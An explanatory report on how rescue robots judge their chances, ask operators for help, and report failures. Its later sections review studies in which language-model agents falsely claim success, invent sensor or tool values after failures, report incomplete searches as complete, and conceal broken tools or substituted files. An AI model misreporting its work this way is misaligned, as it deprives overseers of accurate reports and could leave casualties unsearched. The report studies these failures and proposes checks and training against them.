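Before some of the tasks, the robot's software simulated the drive 100 times. A run scored 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for every move. The software then compared the positive scores with the negative ones. If 80 runs reached the goal in 30 moves each and 20 ended in a crater after 10, the good runs would total 5,600 points and the bad ones −2,200, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. The software turned the ratio into one of five phrases, from "very bad"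 to "very good" confidence. This "confidence" depends on how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen, so it isn't a probability.

Participants had significantly fewer failures with these reports than without any report, but they also aborted more tasks. They lost five points for a failure and three for an abort, so aborting was better than letting the robot drive if it had more than a 60% chance of failing. But in a rescue, aborting a task might leave a casualty unreached.

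Ratings of trust rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), by the same researchers, reports that self-assessments increased trust, improved performance, and helped people make better choices about when to let the robot drive. The evidence that self-assessments improve performance is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they increase trust.

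The first study also shows a weakness of simulation. Some participants had a robot that chose its moves at random half the time, but the simulations apparently modeled a robot that drove well. A robot with a damaged track could make the same mistake and report good confidence because its simulated track still works.

### Noticing that the plan is failing

An estimate made at the door can be wrong two minutes later if part of the ceiling falls. Rerunning the simulations to update the estimate took about 46 seconds each time in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, by members of the same group, so they added a check that takes 0.003 seconds. Once a second, the software compares the robot's position with the position its simulations predicted, and it reruns the simulations only if the difference is surprising.

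The measure of surprise is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the simulations predict that the robot will have travelled 10 metres by now, with a standard deviation of one metre, but it has travelled only 8. On a bell curve, results at least that far from the prediction have a probability of about 5%. If the designers set the threshold at 10%, a result this unlikely triggers new simulations and a new report to the operator.

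In laboratory tests, a wheeled robot drove over sandbags or met a cardboard box in its path. Its observations matched its model's predictions significantly less well when the model left out these obstacles than when it included the sandbags. In simulation, a more sensitive threshold gave more accurate estimates but used more computing time. The laboratory's cameras supplied exact positions, but a robot in smoke might have a poor estimate of where it is. The paper's first author was the only supervisor in the demonstration, so the demonstration doesn't show whether other people would make better decisions. In a fire, 46 seconds is a long time to wait for a new estimate. The robot could immediately report "progress slower than expected" and send the estimate when it is ready.

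Another method checks whether the assumptions behind a plan still hold. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, used it with a robot arm that arranged blocks on a table. The arm's software relied on several assumptions, including that the camera images were current, that nine blocks were on the table and that nothing else was moving them. Small programs checked most of these assumptions, and other programs measured the arm's progress. The software then compared the results with earlier runs to predict whether the arm would finish in time.

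In four simulated mazes, robots that detected more violated assumptions per second generally took longer to finish, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The robot in the corridor might assume that the door opens, that the floor will bear its weight and that the lidar is detecting walls rather than smoke. A failed check also gives the operator a reason. "Door won't open" is more useful than "30% chance of success" because it helps the operator decide what to do next.

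But this method can only detect problems that designers have thought of and can measure. Cao and colleagues left out a check on the camera's calibration because it was hard to do in real time. A follow-up paper, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), adds a second estimate of whether the first prediction is correct. This could catch some bad predictions, though it too would need testing in smoke and rubble.

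### When is help worth the interruption?

Once the robot has an estimate of its chances, it should ask for help if:

(chance of success with help − chance of success alone) × value of success > cost of the interruption

Suppose that success is worth ten minutes of the operator's time, and an interruption normally costs one minute. Help then has to raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Here are four invented cases:

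| Problem | Success alone | Success with help | Expected gain | Cost | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks the route, but the operator has a map showing a way round | 40% | 85% | 4.5 min | 1 min | Yes |
| Smoke blocks the camera, and the operator sees the same smoke | 40% | 44% | 0.4 min | 1 min | No |
| Two doors fit the order, and the operator knows which is right | 80% | 95% | 1.5 min | 1 min | Yes |
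| The same two doors, while the operator is guiding a crew out | 80% | 95% | 1.5 min | 3 min | No |

The robot is as likely to fail in the smoke as in the rubble, but of these two it should ask for help only with the rubble. It should also ask about the two doors, although it would probably choose correctly on its own. A robot that asked whenever its chance of success fell below 50% would interrupt the operator about the smoke but choose a door without asking.

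Whether the robot should ask for help can also depend on how much success matters. If someone was probably lying beyond the smoke, and reaching them was worth 100 minutes of the operator's time, a gain of four percentage points in the chance of reaching them would be worth four minutes, and the robot should ask. Even when it shouldn't ask the operator to steer, it should report "camera blocked by smoke, corridor unsearched". The report takes a few seconds, and the commander may have another robot with a better sensor.

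Help can also make things worse. An operator steering by a poor video picture might drive the robot into a hole that its own sensors would have detected. When help would do more harm than good, the robot shouldn't ask for it, no matter how unsure it is.

The chance of success with help is the hardest figure to estimate. The robot can't calculate it by simulating only itself, so developers need records of what happened when people intervened.

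### Three kinds of alert on a Spot robot

CSIRO, whose researchers ran the Brisbane trials, has built a system that learns from such records. Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained it on 134 simulated missions in which a robot explored tunnels and a person could place waypoints to guide it (*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 2026). The system learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after a person intervened. To teach it when to send an alert, the researchers used a scoring system that rewarded exploration and useful interventions and penalised alerts when the robot could carry on alone.

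Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor site. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert if it had moved less than four centimetres for more than 12 seconds or had explored no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, the trained software decided when to send alerts. In every session, participants also had to accept or reject the robot's labels for pictures of objects it had detected.

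| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

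With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more ground and sent 37% fewer alerts than with the fixed rule, and participants reported the lowest workload. These differences were statistically significant, but the differences in recovery time, trust and perceived usefulness were not.

Based on the averages, the fixed rule produced about eight successful alerts and nine unsuccessful ones per session, compared with about seven and four for the learned system. Most of the alerts the learned system avoided would therefore have achieved little. Avoiding them should also reduce the risk of alarm fatigue, though three ten-minute sessions are too short to show this.

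Jiang and colleagues counted an alert as successful if a person intervened and the robot then explored new ground, but sometimes the robot might have freed itself without help. To check, they replayed 40 situations in simulation, with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help, so the interventions seem to have been useful in those situations.

The participants were mostly novices, and the paper's claim that learned alerts don't harm experts' performance rests on simulated operators modelled on people in an earlier study. A skilled operator might notice a stuck robot before any alert and gain less from the system. The study also measured ground explored rather than casualties found, and a robot can cover a lot of ground without searching it well.

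The outdoor experiment didn't directly test whether the robot's uncertainty is enough to decide when it should ask for help, because no session used alerts based only on uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers stopped training the software to predict how useful help would be, but still trained it to predict the robot's own progress. With this change, the area the robot explored in the ten seconds after an alert fell from 12.0 to 8.1 square metres with simulated novices and from 15.0 to 11.2 with simulated experts. For novices, though, the total area explored hardly changed. In the outdoor sessions, alerts were most common when the software predicted that the robot would make little progress alone and that help would be useful.

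Trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule, though the difference may be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the rule easier to understand because it matched what they could see, such as a robot standing still. A learned alert might get the same benefit by including its reason, such as "no new ground for 10 seconds".

### Help requests with a statistical guarantee

A robot run by a language model may need help because the order is unclear, even if its motors and sensors work perfectly. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for this. It was the first to use conformal prediction to decide when such a robot should ask a question. It works like this:

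1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score passes a threshold. Engineers have already set the threshold using about 400 example situations, so that the right option stays on the list at a chosen rate, such as 85%.
4. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks a person to choose.

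Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which bowl the person means. For a task with several steps, engineers set the threshold using the lowest score the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model was given. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Many of those questions were unavoidable because the model didn't have all the preferences, but a fire crew could hardly work with a robot that asked so often.

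The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, that the model has a correct description of the objects around it, that people answer correctly and that new situations resemble the examples. All four assumptions could fail in a burning building. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan.

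KnowNo also doesn't account for the burden its questions place on the supervisor. It limits how often the robot fails, however many questions the supervisor has to answer. With a weaker language model, it still chose correct plans at the target rate, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

Later methods try to reduce how often the robot asks for help. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained the language model with a penalty that applies when the right action and a wrong one both pass the threshold. They then set the threshold again for the trained model, which preserves the guarantee. In robot planning tasks, their model led to fewer requests for help than models trained in other ways. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model first list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and then use that list to score the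 possible actions. This made the model less overconfident and reduced requests for help, while the resulting lists of actions still usually contained the right one.

In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) separately estimate whether the order is unclear, whether the task is unfamiliar and how likely the plan is to succeed. They combine these estimates into a single figure, which matched the robot's actual success better than KnowNo's confidence did. An operator would probably find the separate estimates more useful, because an unclear order needs a quick answer, while an unfamiliar task may need someone to take over the steering.

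Shift is still a problem for these methods. *INSIGHT* (2025) studies help requests from robots whose models turn images and instructions directly into movements. It includes conformal methods set to miss no more than 20% of the moments when a robot needs help. Since that limit may not hold after a shift, the researchers also tested with moved and unfamiliar objects, though a collapsed building would be a much larger change.

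### Refusing an order or changing the plan

Sometimes a robot can't do what a person asks because it is already doing something more urgent. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate whose help they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone leave the building. Half the players saw only "I'm busy," while the others saw a message explaining that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

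| Trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Just after it | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| At the end of the game | 6.2 | 7.9 |

The explanation didn't prevent trust from dropping at first, but trust then recovered almost completely. In a real fire, trust in the minute after a refusal could matter more than trust at the end of the mission. "I'm busy" is rather rude, so politeness may explain some of the difference. Because players couldn't see the person being helped, an invented excuse might have restored their trust just as well. The game required players to use the robot for some fires, so the study couldn't show whether the explanation would change how much people chose to rely on the robot.

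A robot may also need to explain why it has left its planned route. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, tested such explanations in a search and rescue mission simulated in Minecraft, where a researcher played the robot. The robot explained every departure from the plan to one group, explained only when asked to a second, and never explained to a third. A fourth group also got explanations only on request, but was first trained to ask the robot for information. That group communicated more than the group that always got explanations, but didn't perform or understand the situation any better. Teams did best with a moderate amount of explanation and a robot that volunteered information.

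The robot in the corridor could send one short message when it abandons its route, such as "Leaving corridor, floor unsafe, trying east stairs". It needn't explain minor detours, such as driving around a chair.

### What if the supervisor is busy?

A serious objection to help requests is that they tend to come at the worst time. When thick smoke or a falling ceiling stops the robot, the operator may be dealing with the same emergency. But if the robot asks less often because interruptions have become more disruptive, it may stay silent when a person could save it.

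CSIRO's participants found alerts most helpful when they were busy checking pictures, because they didn't have to keep watching the robot. They also reported a higher workload without alerts than with either kind. But checking pictures could wait a few seconds, unlike a call from a trapped firefighter. Jiang and colleagues' simulated operators always responded immediately, whereas an operator in Brisbane took more than ten minutes to look at a detected survivor.

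The robot should therefore allow for the chance that nobody answers. In the rubble example, help was worth 4.5 minutes. If there is only a 20% chance of an answer in time, the expected gain falls to 0.9 minutes, which is less than the time asking takes up. The robot would do better to back out, report the corridor as unfinished and search the next room.

A robot could also ask for help before it gets stuck, when it is moving more slowly than predicted. The operator may still have time to look at that point, but some of these early requests will be unnecessary because the robot would have got through.

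When the robot can't wait for a reply, its message could include what it will do if nobody responds: "Route blocked. Returning to stairs in 30 seconds unless you take over." An operator who agrees doesn't have to do anything. This works only if the default action is safe. The operator should set it before the mission. Returning to the stairs is usually reasonable, but not if the robot is holding a door open for a crew or has just found someone alive.

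With several robots, one operator may also have to choose which request to answer first, a problem that Jiang and colleagues leave for future work. The operator's screen could rank requests by expected gain per minute of attention instead of by arrival time. A robot beside a possible casualty would then come before one that had been stuck in an empty storeroom for longer.

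## Do robots run by language models report their failures truthfully?

Language models that run robots don't reliably report failures truthfully. In simulations, they often reported finishing tasks they had failed, and a robot that reports success won't ask for help. The most detailed evidence comes from software agents, which are language models that use tools to work with files and databases. Nobody seems to have measured how truthfully a robot run by a language model reports in a real emergency.

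### One false report, three possible faults

Suppose a robot's thermal camera fails at the door of a smoky bedroom, and the language model running the robot reports "no heat found". At least three faults could have produced that report, and the commander can't tell from the words which one occurred.

| Fault | What the model received | What the model did | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
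| Sincere error | An old image of a cool corridor, marked "ok" | Took the image as current | Nothing the model received or wrote contradicts the report |
| Invented value | A blank where the temperature should be | Filled the gap | The log contains no reading that supports the report |
| Concealed failure | An error message | Noted the error, then left it out | The log and the model's notes record the failure |

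An investigator can find an invented value by comparing the report with what the tools returned. It is harder to tell a sincere error from a concealed failure, because that depends on what the model believed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes to be false, and accept three kinds of evidence about belief. The model's context, the text it works from, may clearly state the opposite of the statement. The model may give the opposite answer when researchers remove whatever was pushing it towards a false one. Or it may have gone through training in which it could do well only by learning the fact.

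In the case of the dead camera, an investigator could check the log for an error, then ask the model neutrally whether the camera had worked in the bedroom. If the model answers no, it probably had the information when it wrote the report, though the question might also have prompted it to use a part of the log it had not used before.

Without evidence of an attempt to mislead, it is safer to assume a mistake. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) similarly classes a wrong answer as ordinary error unless other evidence suggests an attempt to mislead. A model could also leave a failure out of a report without meaning to mislead, so "concealed" here describes the report, not the model's motive.

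A report can also be right by luck. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes claims about the world from claims about where information came from. If the bedroom was cool and empty, "no heat found" would be true of the room but would still falsely imply that the robot had looked.

### Simulated robots that reported success

Any of these faults can lead to a false success report, a statement that a task is done when it is not. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of four language models' reports. Each model controlled a simulated one-armed robot in a two-room home, using tools to look around, move, grab and place objects. It ended each task by recording whether it believed it had succeeded, and the researchers compared this report with the state of the simulator.

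Every model except Qwen always put three objects away in a cupboard, and Qwen did so 80% of the time. Swapping a mug and a cube was harder, because the robot could hold only one object at a time and had to put one down in a temporary spot.

| Model | Attempts at the swap | Actual success | Believed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% | Higher than actual |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 100% | No failures to misreport |
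| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% | Higher than actual |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% | 100% |

DeepSeek misreported every one of its roughly 75 failures. Errors in visual perception can't explain this, because the simulator described the surroundings in text and the tools reported whether each action had worked. In some runs, a model didn't start the swap because it treated the swap as already done. A rescue robot that has just searched the first floor might likewise skip the second, treating it as already searched.

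False reports can also affect later tasks. The robot stored each attempt in a memory, labelled with the model's own verdict, and could look up past attempts for guidance. Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories made Qwen slightly worse at the swap as its memory filled.

These figures are weak evidence of which model is most truthful. A model that failed one time in six would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row, so Claude's record could be partly luck. The researchers also ran compressed versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, and the compression may have worsened their results.

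The same Claude model did badly in a test with less information. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or reporting whether a lamp was on. The models had only a camera view, and nothing told them whether an action had worked. They had to end each task with a report, which software checked against the hidden state of the house. The table shows results for four of the models as shares of all tasks.

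| Model | Reached the goal | Sent a false final report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 69.9% |

Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the robot had made no progress. The researchers can't tell whether the models misjudged the scene or used "success" as a standard way to end a task. They also note that requiring a report may reveal errors that a simple stop command would hide, but rescue robots have to send reports too.

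Some models reached the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5 reached the goal in 399 tasks but did not report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving until time ran out. A rescue robot that did this might find a casualty and drive on without telling anyone.

The clearest result from a physical robot is about what the robot did, not what it reported. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that turns images and instructions directly into arm movements. The researchers closed the gripper too early, so the arm's internal sensors indicated a grasp while the camera showed the cup still on the table. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm carried on to the destination without the cup. When the researchers blocked the internal signals, this happened in only 17 trials, but the arm's success rate in normal use fell from 70% to 40%. Carrying on without the cup looks most like a sincere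 error. A robot at a chemical plant might similarly make the movements for closing a valve that it had never gripped.

Images can also make language models less accurate. *Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models* (Ogbadu, Lukin and Matuszek, 2025) matched over 11,000 video frames from disaster-response exercises with people's orders and the robot's actions. Given only the text, GPT-4 classified the orders better than a conventionally trained network. With images added, it did worse and often gave vague or invented answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and its task was to interpret orders, so this is weak evidence about how current models report failures.

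### Software agents that claim to be finished

Researchers have studied false reports in much more detail in software agents than in robots. Inferring that their results also apply to robots seems reasonable, because in both cases a language model calls tools, receives text back and writes a report. But a robot's tools fail in different ways from a database, and an operator watching the robot's video may notice an error that nobody would see in a file.

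*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed agents doing everyday tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like email, payments and shopping. Each agent recorded "success" or "fail" when it finished, and automatic tests checked whether the apps had changed as they should. Of the 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status, the agents had marked 1,425 (75.8%) as "success".

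The three-quarters figure covers only failures, so it does not mean that three-quarters of success reports were false. It also leaves out 3,120 attempts with no recorded status and two agent designs that always recorded "success" on finishing. The models, which included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are now old.

Advani also examined 9,876 customer-service conversations by eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Because they usually succeeded, only about one claim of success in nine was false, assuming they also claimed success whenever they succeeded. An incident commander would probably find that rate harder to deal with than a much higher one, because people have little reason to check reports that are usually right.

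In telephone-support tasks, the agent claimed success in only 3% of the tasks it failed. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the state of things independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed problems early. But Advani can't rule out other explanations, because only one group of tasks allowed such checks.

### Readings that no tool returned

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a sensor reading, and made sure that no tool call returned anything usable. The main analysis covers 688 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A response counted as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value as real or gave a false reason for not answering, such as claiming it lacked permission. Nearly all the dishonest responses presented unsupported values.

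The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned. The last column suggests what the same failure might look like on a rescue robot.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses | Possible case on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | Room number withheld from a floor plan |
| A corrupted value | 23.3% | Garbled temperature from a damaged sensor |
| Out-of-date data | 18.6% | Thermal image from before the camera died |
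| Data without the field requested | 14.0% | Battery level but no temperature |
| An empty result | 8.1% | Empty list of detections because no image arrived |
| A message cut off too early | 3.5% | Lost link halfway through a reading |
| An error or timeout message | 0.0% | "Thermal camera not responding" |

Overall, 14.1% of responses were dishonest when the researchers used their own instructions, which told the model to base its answer on the tool's result. The rate was 10.2% without that instruction and 24.7% with the standard instructions of CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building agents. Sethi and colleagues examined nine such toolkits, and none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

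Only one of 5,111 model responses gave a doubtful value with a warning. A fire service therefore can't count on a language model to add "possible" or "unconfirmed" by itself.

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% by instructing the model to write a line before each answer giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Instructions to check the result that did not provide a failure label reduced the rate only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. The label seems to help because it gives the model something acceptable to write in place of an answer.

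The same addition worked less well in three existing toolkits. It cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% in CrewAI, but only from 12.1% to 5.8% in smolagents. A larger Gemini model judged the responses, and one person checked a sample of 30. Three other models also invented values, and the smaller ones did so more often.

A robot could use the same method by putting "thermal camera: OK" or "thermal camera: FAILED" before any finding that depends on the camera. The operator's software could also flag reports with no status line, since responses that omitted the line invented values nearly half the time. But every tool result in these tests was unusable, so the tests don't show how often a model would write "FAILED" about a good reading. Operators might start to ignore the status line if it gave false alarms about working sensors.

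### Searches reported as complete

A report can be untrue even if every tool works. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review sets of files and report what they had covered. An agent overclaims if it reports work that does not appear in its own log. The test leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

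The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely reported that the review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and acknowledged it in 19.6%. The combined share of false reports and unmentioned gaps ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the luna version of GPT-5.6.

The equivalent in a building would be a robot reporting "second floor searched" after passing three closed doors. Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files to measure how many went unreported when agents left gaps. Agents that covered every file failed to report 32% of the defects, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review and 77% for agents that admitted gaps. But when agents admitted gaps, their readers knew that someone had to look again.

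Teams of agents had the same problem. When the researchers required six of the models to hand parts of the work to helper agents, the reviews generally covered more files. But in between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, the agents hid or denied the gap. A language model that combines reports from several robots might turn "east wing not reached" from one robot into "building searched".

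These rates aren't necessarily typical of all work. The study used only five kinds of review, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They used another language model to classify the agents' claims, but determined directly from each agent's log which files it had covered.

It is also unclear whether overclaiming is a knowing falsehood or a failure to check. The agent's context shows which files it opened, so a false claim of completeness could count as a knowing falsehood under the definition in *Telling FIBS*. But a model may not use everything in its context. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested six open models on household tasks in a text game. The best model still solved 75% of new games after the researchers blanked out every description of what it observed, apparently by relying on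 a routine and the list of allowed actions. An agent that overclaims might similarly write the usual ending to a review without checking it against the log.

### Failures left out of the report

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the strongest signs of concealed failure in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as asked because a tool was broken or missing, or a file was useless or didn't exist. GPT-5 was given the task, the file's contents and the agent's response, and judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

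When the agents' file-reading tool was broken, they didn't mention it in 62.5% of answers on average. In other tasks, the agents couldn't open the right file but could open one with a similar name, and in 53.6% of answers they used the wrong file without disclosing the switch. A robot that did this might navigate using the plan of the wrong building. When the task was to download a document that did not exist, the agents made up a file in 45% of cases and passed it off as the requested document.

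Some logs show that the agent had detected the problem. In one, an agent looking for a medicine's dose recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose anyway. This record is better evidence of concealed failure than a false answer alone. But Guo and colleagues chose ten logs as illustrations, so the logs can't show how often agents conceal failures. Their definition of deception would also include sincere errors, because it covers any report that makes a task look more successful than it was.

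Many tasks required a strict answer format, such as one choice from a list. When this requirement was removed, three models that had often hidden failures left the problem out of 48% to 73% of their answers, down from 88% to 95%. A rescue form that offers only "casualty" and "no casualty" could also lead a robot to hide failures, so it should include "not searched" and "sensor failed" as well.

Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also reduced undisclosed failures, from 64% to 25% for one model and from 83% to 50% for another.

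### Told of a failure, or left to infer it

Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that models usually report a failure stated in their input but often miss one they have to infer. If the dead thermal camera triggers an error message, the model can simply report it. If the camera software instead sends an old image marked "ok", the model has to notice that the image hasn't changed while the robot moved, even though the status and the question both make it easy to answer as if the camera were working.

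A test on simulated robots supports this explanation. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), a robot arm dropped objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the object's surface was too slippery. The researchers asked six open models for the cause. From camera images, none of the models did better than always guessing the most common cause, which would have been right 40% of the time. When the researchers supplied the arm's force-sensor readings as ten lines of text, four of the six scored between 46% and 54%.

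That is still poor, since a simple program identified the cause from the same sensors 99% of the time. But when Pathak and Krishna stated the relevant fact about a scene in one sentence, the models they tested picked the right cause at least 90% of the time. This suggests the models were much better at using the fact than at finding it. Each type of failure had only about 35 test cases, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

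Telling a model about a problem doesn't always make its report truthful, however. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' tests often returned error messages, and DeepSeek reported success in every swap even though its tools indicated that actions had failed. In the camera-only test, Chen and colleagues also told the models when something blocked the robot's path or an object was out of reach. This cut Claude's false reports by 23 percentage points but GPT-5.4's by less than four.

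The difference may lie in how directly the report concerns the failure. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value from one tool, so after an error there was little else to write about. Guo and colleagues' agents had other files to try, a form to fill in and sometimes a second task to finish, so their reports could leave out an early error. A search of a burning building is more like Guo and colleagues' tasks, because the camera might fail in the first room and the model might write its report ten rooms later.

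Robot software could therefore detect silent failures and report them to the model in words. For example, if the thermal image doesn't change for five seconds while the robot is moving, the software could replace the image with "thermal camera failed at 14:22" and repeat that line when it asks the model for a report. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. It would work only for failures that engineers can anticipate, which is one reason to consider also training models to report honestly and checking their reports independently.

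### What a drill would have to measure

None of these studies measured what a physical robot reported during an emergency or a realistic drill. Newer models now run real robot arms. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra in simulation and on a physical robot, and people judge the physical trials from video. In the simulated trials, a model's request to stop takes effect only if an independent evaluator confirms success. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but the resulting success rate doesn't show how often the model would have stopped too early and reported that it had finished.

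*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) advises judging success with a checker that has access to facts the robot can't observe, and never accepting the model's own claim or a successful tool result as proof. In a real fire, such a checker may not exist, because nobody knows for certain who is in the bedroom. A fire service could provide one in a training building, because the instructors know where every mannequin is.

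Testers could run a drill several times and disable the robot's thermal camera in a different way each time, with a clear error message, a blank reading or a frozen image marked "ok". After each run, they could compare the robot's report with its log and ask the model neutrally whether the camera had worked. The camera should work throughout some runs, so that testers can count how often the model wrongly reports a failure. The drill should take place in real smoke with a poor radio link, and last long enough for the robot to search several rooms after the camera fails, because it is not yet known how any of these conditions affects the truthfulness of the robot's reports.

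## Can robots run by language models be trained to report honestly?

Training can make a language model report its confidence and failures more honestly, but the improvement shrinks on unfamiliar tasks. Two runs of the same training can also produce models that admit failure at very different rates. Nobody seems to have tested such training on a rescue robot, so for now a robot's reports also need checks that don't depend on the model's honesty.

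### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

Developers often improve language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose someone asks a model which room a casualty is in, and its best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still score better if the chance were only 1%.

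*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring helps explain why models keep giving confident wrong answers. Of the ten popular language model tests it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

They suggest that each test question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0, but a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average score is:

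p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. With a target of 75%, it costs 3. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

A rescue robot's confidence target would have to match the confidence at which sending a crew becomes worthwhile, which can be as low as 10%. With a target of 75%, the robot would learn not to report the warm shape in the corridor. It would usually be better to have the robot report the shape with a confidence figure and to score that figure in training.

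### Scoring the confidence figure

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the finding is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a lower score is better. Suppose the warm shape really has a 60% chance of being a person:

| Claimed confidence | Penalty if it is a person | Penalty if it isn't | Average penalty |
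|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.36 |

For the 95% claim, the average is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.36. In general, if the true chance is p and the robot claims q, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The robot's claim affects only (q − p)², which is zero when the claim equals the true chance. Claiming too little therefore adds the same penalty as claiming too much by the same amount. The remaining 0.24 is p(1 − p), which does not depend on the claim.

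Statisticians call a rule like this a proper scoring rule, because an accurate figure gets the best average score. Squaring the difference is essential here. If the penalty were the plain difference, a robot that is right 60% of the time would get an average penalty of 0.48 for claiming 60% and only 0.40 for claiming 100%, so training would teach it to claim certainty.

A reward based only on the Brier score has a loophole, though. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and claiming 0% confidence in it. A robot could learn to report a casualty inside the fuse box, confidence zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by subtracting the Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

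reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

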